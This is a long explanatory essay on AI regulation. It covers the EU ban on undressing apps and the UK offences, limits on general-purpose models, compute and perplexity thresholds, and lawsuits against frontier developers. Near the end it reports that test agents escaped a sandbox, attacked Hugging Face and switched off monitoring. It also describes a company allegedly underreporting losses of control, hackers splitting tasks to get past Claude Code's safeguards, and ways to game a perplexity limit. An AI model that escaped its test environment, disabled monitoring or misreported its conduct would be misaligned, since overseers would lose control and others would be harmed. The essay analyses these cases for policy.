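Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards. Developers already use some of them, such as data filtering, refusal training, and input and output filters. The others are safe prompt design, restrictions on use, software that detects abuse, and a way for people to report an image and have the provider act. A provider does not need all of them, but its measures have to be reasonable for the particular system and match the state of the art.

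The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital also accepts safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so a company whose filter usually works cannot be sure that it complies. Courts have good reason to follow the recital, because a standard that tolerated no failures would remove almost every image editor from the market.

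Fines under the AI Act can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure is the maximum. An undressing site with a turnover of €3 million therefore risks a fine of at most €210,000, and the largest threat to its business is an order to leave the market.

### Four cases

An app built and advertised to undress anyone in a photograph falls under the first route. Describing it instead as a tool for consenting adults should not help its operator unless the product also changes. Recital 12 requires such a system to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, and a checkbox records only the uploader's claim that the person consented. If an authority could not prove the app's real purpose, it could use the second route, because the abuse is easy to foresee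 and the app does nothing effective to prevent it.

An operator could design a lawful version of such an app, such as one for adult performers who want synthetic pictures of themselves. The app might compare a live video of the performer with the uploaded face and ask the performer to approve each edit. It would then hold sensitive data about faces and sexual images, which EU data protection law regulates strictly.

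After Grok, no provider of a powerful image editor can plausibly argue that it couldn't foresee users making sexual images without consent. The case of a general image editor with filters therefore depends on how easily users can get the forbidden output and how good the safeguards are. OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of real people, but Köver notes that users can get around the blocks.

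An image editor can be easy to abuse even if its filter rarely fails. Suppose the filter misses 2 per cent of disguised requests and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one picture. If the provider suspends the account after three attempts, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. An authority should therefore test what a persistent user can achieve, and a provider should combine its filter with software that detects repeated attempts.

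The version of Grok available in early January 2026 would probably have failed this test. The output was foreseeable after the first days, users reproduced it on an enormous scale, and a subscription fee does not stop subscribers from generating images that undress people. Later versions are harder to judge because the company had added blocks, and the result would depend on whether those blocks matched the state of the art.

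Suppose a developer filters nude pictures out of an image model's training data, adds a safety filter and publishes the weights. Someone else then retrains the model on pornography and offers it through an undressing website. The retraining is probably a significant technical modification, so the original developer should not be liable. Köver explains that the modified system counts as a new one, and that the person who modified it is responsible for it.

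The original developer's position is weaker if the unfiltered model can make convincing nudes and a user can easily switch off the filter, as with early versions of Stable Diffusion. A court may not consider switching off the filter a significant modification. The developer could argue that the ban covers AI systems, and that the AI Act treats a model without an interface as a component rather than a system. This argument would not help a developer that publishes a complete program with the model.

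The duty to correct misuse also has limited value once people have downloaded a system. The developer can fix the next version and warn websites that host the old one, but cannot recall copies from private computers. Recital 12 takes into account how a provider distributes its system, including through open-source releases.

Suppose the owner of a marketing firm tricks a well-protected image editor into making a nude picture of a competitor. The firm is liable as a deployer because its owner used the system for the forbidden purpose, even though the system itself is lawful. The provider is not liable if its safeguards were adequate, but it has to respond once it learns of the trick. If the editor had produced the nude by accident, the firm would not have broken the ban.

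The result is probably different for a teenager at home who does the same to a classmate, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. Many of the people who make these pictures probably fall into that group. The ban therefore mainly affects companies, and victims still depend on national criminal law, which differs between countries.

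### Objections to the European text

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine human rights and digital rights organisations, warns that a broad ban could affect sex workers, consensual adult images, sexual health information and security research. The ban as written does not cover most of these uses, because it applies only to realistic images of an identifiable person who has not consented. But it does not require companies to allow them. EDRi's fear of excessive filtering is therefore reasonable even if every court reads the ban narrowly, since a company risks a large fine for blocking too little and usually only annoys a few customers by blocking too much.

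Like AlgorithmWatch, EDRi argues that a provider should not be liable merely because someone can trick or adapt a general system. The final text largely meets this request by making liability depend on whether safeguards are inadequate. It still requires providers to anticipate foreseeable tricks, including those that users already discuss in online forums. This burden is fair for a company with a safety team but may be heavy for a volunteer who publishes a model, and authorities should consider this when deciding what is reasonable.

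Companies may find the standard vague, as the laboratory did in *LabMD*. But a more precise list of safeguards could become outdated within months, and a company could install all of them while its users kept making fake nude images of people. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, but it will accept comments until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the compliance deadline. Authorities would be wise to reserve large fines for obvious cases until the final version appears.

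Other critics think the ban covers too little. Silvia Semenzin, who researches digital violence, told Soares that a Muslim woman may experience a fake picture of herself without a hijab as a serious violation, even though the picture shows no intimate parts under the EU's definition. A definition based on each victim's sense of intimacy would protect her, but the provider of an image editor could not know in advance which pictures to block. Conduct rules such as privacy or harassment laws suit these cases better, because a court can consider what the picture meant to the person in it.

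Semenzin also wants the maker of a picture to prove consent, so that victims do not have to prove its absence. The ban partly does this, since an undressing tool must be able to demonstrate consent, but a general editor has no such duty. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had proposed that apps obtain consent for every edited picture of a real person, apart from art and satire. Parliament and the member states rightly did not go that far, because anyone brightening a group photograph from a wedding would have needed permission from every guest in it.

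EDRi's last complaint is that a company in the EU may still develop systems for export that it cannot sell in the EU. Most of the victims would then live outside the EU, but a foreign website could also use an exported system to make fake nude images of Europeans.

### The first days of enforcement

Mantzarlis found nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites online, and the same audit shows how weak their safeguards are. None of the ten sites the reporters tested rejected the test picture because of its content, and eight began undressing the person in it without payment. The most-visited sites received more than 38 million visits in October, including 6.3 million from the EU.

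The tenth site, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to be down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This would be expected if the ban works best on operators that a European authority can reach, though a single site is weak evidence. The Austrian politician Lena Schilling, herself a target of fake sexual images, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". One day is too short to judge a ban, but the operators had known the date since July.

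National authorities do most of the enforcement, and many were not ready. Soares reported in June that only eight member states had chosen an authority for the AI Act, and that even these needed national legislation before they could use their powers. Italy and Denmark were among the few that had passed such legislation. Germany has since given the task to its Federal Network Agency. Austria's Green party complained in *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a statement issued on the first day of the ban, that Austria still had no responsible authority.

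The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission also has powers over AI systems inside very large online platforms. Grok fits both descriptions, so the Commission would probably handle a case against it. A national authority normally handles an undressing site that runs someone else's model, and it may have fewer staff and little experience of tracing anonymous operators.

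Victims can complain to an authority or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the ban's first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep undressing tools off their app stores, search engine and social networks. These companies are a practical target, since Mantzarlis found that the sites rely on Google and the internet company Cloudflare to operate, and that the platform behind one of them advertised on Meta.

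Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want to give such intermediaries a legal duty to check their customers. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes, though only eight had manipulated pictures online at the time. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing tool. The owner of such a page may not provide an AI system at all, so the researchers want the ban to cover these pages too.

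Since a test with an invented face cannot prove a breach, Mantzarlis suggests that inspectors use real photographs donated by volunteers, or get full access to how a site processes its uploads. Donated photographs would work well because the volunteers have consented, so nobody is abused, and inspectors can withhold evidence of that consent to see whether the site asks for it.

At least two of the tested sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If an authority closes one of these sites, another operator can open a new one using the same model. The new site will earn less, however, if search engines, advertisers and payment companies quickly stop dealing with it.

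### The British offences

Since 29 June 2026, Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer an undressing tool (a "generator of purported intimate images"), which can be a program, a file or an online service. The test is whether a reasonable person would think that the accused was supplying it to create such images. The accused has a defence if they can prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent.

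Another section of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* concerns tools for making child abuse images. It also covers possession, so the police could act against someone who keeps such a tool on a private computer without sharing it. This offence did not take effect when the Act became law.

| | EU ban | UK offence for intimate images | UK offence for child abuse images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Offering a system, or using it professionally for the forbidden purpose | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool | The same acts, and possessing a tool |
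| General-purpose tools | Liable if the output is foreseeable and safeguards are inadequate | Liable if a reasonable person would think the tool is for such images | Liable if someone made or adapted the tool for such images |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover | Three years in prison and an unlimited fine | Five years in prison and an unlimited fine |

The British offence for intimate images is stricter on specialised tools than the EU ban. The accused must prove that they took "all" reasonable steps, and directors who agreed to the offence can go to prison. The offence also applies to British citizens and companies that act abroad, which closes the export gap that EDRi criticises in EU law. But a reasonable person might not think that a company supplies a general image editor for making fake nudes, even if its filters are poor, so the EU's second route fits a case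 like Grok's better.

Britain also punishes the user. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in a section headed *Other provision about use of, or access to, data*, it is an offence to intentionally make a fake intimate image of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes the adult does. The offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data Use and Access Bill*. The teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home could therefore be prosecuted in England if the classmate is an adult, and other laws protect children. The ban on tools helps to enforce the offence of making an image, which is hard to detect when the maker never shares the picture. In October the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on enforcing the ban.

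### The free-speech objection

A ban on an image tool restricts expression. The EU acknowledges this in recital 14 but considers the restriction proportionate. Its reasons are that the ban covers only realistic, more explicit pictures of identifiable people who have not consented, and requires only that general tools have reasonable safeguards. The ban has no exception for satire. An artist who wants to mock a president with a nude picture may draw a caricature, but a provider has to prevent the photographic version. The American Take It Down Act, by contrast, exempts fake nudes of adults that are a matter of public concern.

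The objection is stronger in American law. A statute that restricts speech because of its content usually has to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Opponents of a ban on tools can argue that the state should instead punish the people who publish the images. They can also cite *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on realistic sexual images of children made without real children. That precedent would make the EU's second prohibition hard to defend for material that is entirely synthetic and not legally obscene.

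The Court's reasoning is less helpful to a company that offers fake nudes of real people, because it relied partly on the absence of a real victim, and a fake nude of an identifiable woman harms her. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld a state law against publishing private sexual images without consent, and accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting people from this harm. That case concerned a man who had shared a video, so it did not decide whether a state may ban a company from supplying a tool that makes such images.

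xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on undressing tools may produce the first detailed ruling on whether such a ban is lawful. Local authorities can also act without a new statute on images. In 2024 the San Francisco city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites under existing rules on unfair business practices. Such suits target companies that openly sell the abuse, so shutting them down restricts very little lawful expression.

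A ban on general image editors is much harder to defend. If a state made a company liable for every fake nude its filters missed, the company might stop editing photographs of people, and customers would lose a tool for portraits, journalism and political satire. A duty to adopt reasonable safeguards would be easier to justify if the company could meet it without removing the editor.

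## Limits on general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, can write software, explain chemistry and translate contracts. Nobody can list in advance what people will do with them, whereas an image editor has one notorious abuse that a legislature can describe in a paragraph. Developers can seldom remove one ability without affecting others, so a regulator worried about a particular ability may have to choose between withdrawing the whole model and forbidding the harmful use.

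Lawmakers disagree about whether to regulate the uses of a model, the model itself or the company that develops it. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

### Rules on uses

The argument for regulating uses is that a model seldom has the information to distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal tricks people into opening a dangerous link. The email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. To reliably stop its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather improve defences such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

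They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most of the questions an attacker would ask concern ordinary laboratory work, so guaranteeing that a model never helped would require it to refuse all questions about bioengineering. They make an exception for material that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included nude images made without consent in this exception, then corrected themselves because a model cannot determine whether the person pictured consented. They still accept that developers may reasonably block all nudes, since users would lose much less than if a model refused to write emails.

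The reply *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts many of these points but rejects the general conclusion. Some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, so a regulator has to choose case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor were also writing when chatbots mostly produced text for people to act on. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now open web pages and run programs, so they have more information about what a user is doing. Even so, the hackers who used Claude Code in 2025 got past its safeguards by dividing their attack into harmless-looking tasks, much as one would expect from the phishing example.

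### Rules on models

A rule on models reaches many people through a few companies. Suppose a model has a billion users, and ten of them would use it to start an epidemic if they could. The police would have to find those ten, while the developer could restrict what the model does for every user with a single decision. Punishment is also a poor remedy for an epidemic, because no offender could compensate the victims, and someone willing to die in the attack has no reason to fear prison.

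Regulators can also anticipate large models, because pretraining them takes enormous amounts of computing power. Caputo (2025) explains that governments can track who is buying that computing power, roughly predict how capable the next model will be, and prepare for it without burdening users or small companies. But Caputo also sees growing evidence that companies are moving away from improving models through larger pretraining runs, which would weaken any rule that depends on them.

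The drawback is that the developer's decision also affects the other 999,999,990 users. A rule on models is therefore easiest to justify when the harm is severe and the model adds substantially to what people could do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this addition the marginal risk. In 2024 they judged that open models posed a low marginal risk in helping people find software flaws and a substantial one in producing sexual images without consent. The first judgement needs updating, because companies have since restricted models over their hacking ability.

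### Rules on developers

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. A law could apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research. Similarly, bank regulators examine how a bank manages its risks as well as the loans it sells.

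Regulating the developers of large models suits dangers that arise inside a company before a model is released. For example, a developer can lose control of an agent during a test or let a thief copy a model's weights. This approach also spares start-ups that adapt someone else's model. Its main weakness is that size is an imperfect sign of danger. As training becomes cheaper, a small company may be able to build a model that only the largest companies could afford a few years earlier.

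Three invented cases show where each kind of rule would fail.

| Case | Rule on uses | Rule on models | Rule on large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster gets a chatbot to write phishing emails | Punishes the fraudster | Blocks many ordinary emails too | Can make the company look for abusive accounts |
| A small company publishes a model that helps design viruses | Applies only after someone misuses it | Works if it depends on ability, but may fail if it depends on computing power | Does not cover the company |
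| Agents escape from a large company's test and attack another firm | Finds no user to punish | Comes too late if it starts at release | Can require secure testing |

Only the rule on developers deals well with the escaped agents, but it does nothing about the small company's virus model. The approaches therefore work better together. Lawmakers also have to decide what to require of those they regulate. A law on large developers could forbid them to release dangerous models, or only require them to publish a safety plan.

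### California and the European Union

California's legislature passed the first major American bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train, along with some expensive adaptations of them. The bill would have forbidden a developer to release such a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of similar gravity. It would also have required the developer to be able to shut down every copy it controlled.

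Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His veto message made two main objections. The first was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The second was that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, whether or not a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection supports covering more models, while the second supports regulating uses. Newsom did not want to wait for a catastrophe before acting, however, and asked a group of experts for advice.

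*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) favoured transparency and outside checks. Governor Newsom then signed SB 53 in September 2025. It keeps the earlier bill's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations but drops the ban on releasing a dangerous model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

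The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer calculations if they are capable or widely used enough.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
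| What it forbids | Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and breaking the company's own plan | No particular ability, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| What the developer must do | Secure the model, prepare a shutdown and hire auditors | Write a safety plan and follow it | Test the model, reduce systemic risks and protect the model from theft |
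| What it must report | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Critical incidents, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | That the model has reached the threshold, and serious incidents |

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so it stops hardly any lawful use. It is also easy to satisfy, because the company writes its own safety plan and may change it if it publishes its reasons. ARI, an American advocacy group, complains in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no American law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. It adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The EU rules go further by requiring developers to reduce the risks they find.

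The strictest American practice may not be based on any statute. ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria", while three states had passed laws requiring safety plans. A company that does not know the criteria cannot design a model to meet them or show a court that the government misapplied them.

### Why computing thresholds are losing their value

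A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it works only if more computing means a more dangerous model. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining used 90 to 99 per cent of the computing in a training run when the EU drafted its law, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Much of a model's ability now comes from other methods, such as training it on a stronger model's output or rewarding it for solving problems. Existing rules often don't count the computing these methods use.

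The thresholds had fallen behind by December 2026, when Anthropic revealed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant noted that this figure includes training after pretraining, and another that the company's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

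SB 53's computing threshold includes later training, but a model can still be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California law. This supports Newsom's first objection to SB 1047. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers many of these models, but it will also cover a growing number of ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. A legislature could keep the threshold as a quick first check and let a regulator add models that perform well on tests of dangerous abilities, as the EU partly does.

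### A proposed limit on capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common capability limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, extended the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability.

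*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's Altman and Brockman. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set it, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

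To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each word, or part of a word, that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the model's loss:

- Loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n
- Perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the proposed limit would bar companies from going below a set perplexity.

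Perplexity after pretraining reflects general ability, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained a good guide to progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But it cannot reflect what a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed OpenAI's data and published Anthropic's own, but identified three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

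| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objected that companies could evade a limit on pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he argued that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable, at almost no cost. The limit would also encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that badly designed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent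 incidents.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows that a developer could easily evade a perplexity limit by building a model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity would be infinite. It would therefore meet any limit on how low perplexity may go, while losing almost none of its usefulness. An auditor would notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was a trick.

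They also warn about discoveries that companies make but do not use during a slowdown. If someone steals these discoveries, or a company leaves the agreement, capabilities could jump. They still support the proposal, provided a competent third party settles disputes. A temporary delay gives people more time to prepare, and once companies had a standard, they could add further limits to it.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. These measures are closer to the dangers a limit is meant to prevent, but companies could evade them too. A company could delay the last part of a model's training until after the test, so auditors would need to be able to re-examine the model later.

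A limit on general capability would hold back a model's help with medicine as much as its help with hacking. That is hard to justify for a particular abuse such as fraud, which a narrower rule can address. The case for a limit is stronger when the concern is a loss of human control over AI, because the danger comes from general ability and nobody could repair the damage afterwards. Companies would also need legal advice before agreeing with competitors to hold back their products, since such an agreement may breach antitrust law.

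### The request to pause cryptography research

A narrower dispute arose in December 2026 over cryptography, the science of codes that protect messages, payments and software updates. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps to protect American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on the subject. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found.

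*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause. The companies said the cryptographic weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, one of the founders of modern cryptography, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she reasoned that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If a foreign laboratory can find the same weakness, a pause in America leaves it unrepaired for longer.

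Her argument is strong against a long pause but weaker against a short period of secrecy. Banks and software makers need time to replace a broken code, and publishing an attack before they have done so would help criminals most. The companies' safeguards are a more doubtful compromise, because they may also turn away engineers who want to test a code.

The NSA made a request, so the companies could refuse and no judge had to review it. An informal request saves time in an emergency, but it also hides the agency's reasons from the public. The NSA both protects codes and breaks them, and outsiders cannot tell which of these aims a request for silence serves. An order to stop publishing would face a constitutional challenge, since a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects encryption source code.

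### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack that no user had requested. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in earlier weeks that agents had escaped.

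The suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public. The state alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI responded that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It also pointed to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

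The state relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with rights the whole community shares. It seeks four kinds of relief, which differ in how closely they relate to the alleged wrong.

- **Court orders to end the unlawful practices and the nuisance.** These relate closely to the allegations if they concern how OpenAI tests its models and what it tells the public. They would leave its products on sale.
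- **Civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants.** These relate to the violations by definition, but the total depends on how the court counts them. If it counted 80 incidents once for each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, they could be enormous.
- **Return of money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly.** This fits the claim of deception better than the attack, and the state would have to connect customers' payments to the misleading statements.
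- **Surrender of profits from the violations.** The connection is hard to measure, because the agents were taking part in a test and sold nothing. The state could argue that OpenAI saved money or released products sooner by testing carelessly.

The wording of the orders will matter most. An order to "test models safely" would invite the vagueness objection that defeated the data security order in *LabMD*, although that decision does not bind a California court. A judge could instead forbid OpenAI from running models without their usual safeguards on any system connected to the internet, and require that a person be able to stop every test. Monitoring software alone would be a weak remedy because, as Boone notes, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off.

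OpenAI can argue that it has already fixed the problem by isolating its tests further and restricting their internet access. The state's best answer is that a company that lost control of its agents more than 80 times may well do so again. An order of this kind restricts research inside one company and takes nothing away from ChatGPT users.

### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a much broader case in San Francisco. As Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division and want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They too rely on California's law against unfair business practices. As evidence of the danger, they cite warnings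 by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

The order the plaintiffs seek fits the harm they fear. If more capable models could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a court that waited for the damage would act too late. The order fits the companies' past conduct much less well, because it would treat all five the same despite their different models, safeguards and records. A company leader's warning that AI might one day be disastrous does not prove that the company's next model will be. The order would also stop work on models that might help to cure diseases or repair software.

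Unlike the state, the nonprofits can sue under California's unfair-practices law only if they lost money or property because of the practice, a requirement that has applied to private plaintiffs since 2004. The California Supreme Court eased this requirement for organisations in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that an association may sue if it spent resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. A campaign group that paid staff to respond to AI risks might qualify, but it would have to separate that spending from the cost of the lawsuit.

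If the plaintiffs won, the judge would have to define the "most advanced" models and would face the problems that Kaplan and others found with OpenAI's proposal. A limit on computing power would miss efficient models, and a limit on perplexity would miss what models learn later. The order also would not bind companies outside the case, including Chinese developers whose open-weight models are only months behind. The plaintiffs would have a better chance with a narrower request, such as an order barring a company that has lost control of its agents from training a more capable model until outside testers confirm that it has fixed the failure.

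## Comparing the remedies case by case

The nonprofits want a court to act before frontier models do harm, but much of the law waits for harm and then makes someone pay. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared the two approaches for accidents. Safety regulation requires precautions in advance, while liability makes people pay for the harm they cause. Which works better depends on four things:

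- Who knows more about the risk. A company that understands its product better than the regulator does can choose suitable precautions itself, which favours liability.
- Whether the offender can pay. A company with €1 million loses no more by causing €100 million of harm than by causing €1 million, which favours regulation.
- Whether the offender is likely to escape a lawsuit. Victims may not know who harmed them, which also favours regulation.
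- What each approach costs to run. Courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check careful companies too, which often favours liability.

These considerations favour acting early against an undressing website. Legislators know as well as the operator what the site does to its victims, the operator may be anonymous and have little money, and many victims never find the pictures. The same considerations favour acting later against a program that gives businesses poor tax advice, because no regulator can list the wrong answers in advance, and a customer knows who sold the program and can usually prove the loss.

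*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) expresses the problem of weak incentives as a formula. Suppose a company may cause harm h, has assets y, and would be sued with probability q if the harm occurred. It will take precautions as if the harm were only q × min(h, y), where min means the smaller of the two. A developer that could cause €50 million of harm, but has €10 million in assets and a one-in-two chance of being sued, would act as if only €5 million were at stake.

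The regulator in this model cannot tell which companies are riskier, so it sets one standard for all of them, suited to the average. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. Regulation works better than liability if companies are much alike, or if they have few assets or seldom face lawsuits. Using both regulation and liability is often better still. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the fear of lawsuits makes the more dangerous companies exceed it.

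*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which applies the theory to frontier AI, notes that studies of environmental damage have found that limited assets strongly weaken incentives in practice. It adds that a company unable to pay for a disaster has no reason to insure against one voluntarily, so a government that wants insurers to supervise AI developers has to make the insurance compulsory.

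### Preventing acts, punishing acts and punishing harm

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) widened the comparison to include injunctions, criminal law and taxes on risky activities. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003), a later book chapter, follows the same outline and explains when the state should step in, whether by preventing an act, punishing the act regardless of harm, or punishing only the harm.

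The less the state knows about an act, the longer it should wait before intervening. If it cannot tell whether someone carrying a gun will threaten anybody, it may do better to punish people who brandish guns than to forbid carrying them. Prevention is more attractive when offenders are hard to catch and a barrier is cheap. For example, a fence around a reservoir costs less than police officers watching for polluters. But putting an officer in every car would be too expensive, so the state punishes bad drivers instead.

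A filter that checks every request to an AI model does roughly what the officer in the car would do, but it costs very little per request. The larger drawback is usually that it blocks some lawful requests by mistake, because it has far less information about a user's purpose than an officer has about the road.

Punishing a risky act can also deter people who could never pay for the harm. In one of Shavell's examples, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is undesirable. If the state imposes a penalty only when the harm occurs, it cannot deter anyone with assets below 500, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of only 50. If it fines everyone who commits the act 100, it can deter anyone with assets of at least 50. If the authorities catch only half of those who commit the act,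 the necessary assets rise only to 100.

A legislature could apply this reasoning to a start-up that publishes a powerful biological model without testing it. The start-up could not compensate the victims of an epidemic, but it could pay a fine for skipping the test. But the legislature would have to know which tests are worth requiring. Shavell observes that safety rules mostly cover precautions that are easy to judge and inspect, such as hotel sprinklers, and seldom cover matters such as how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement.

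### A simple comparison

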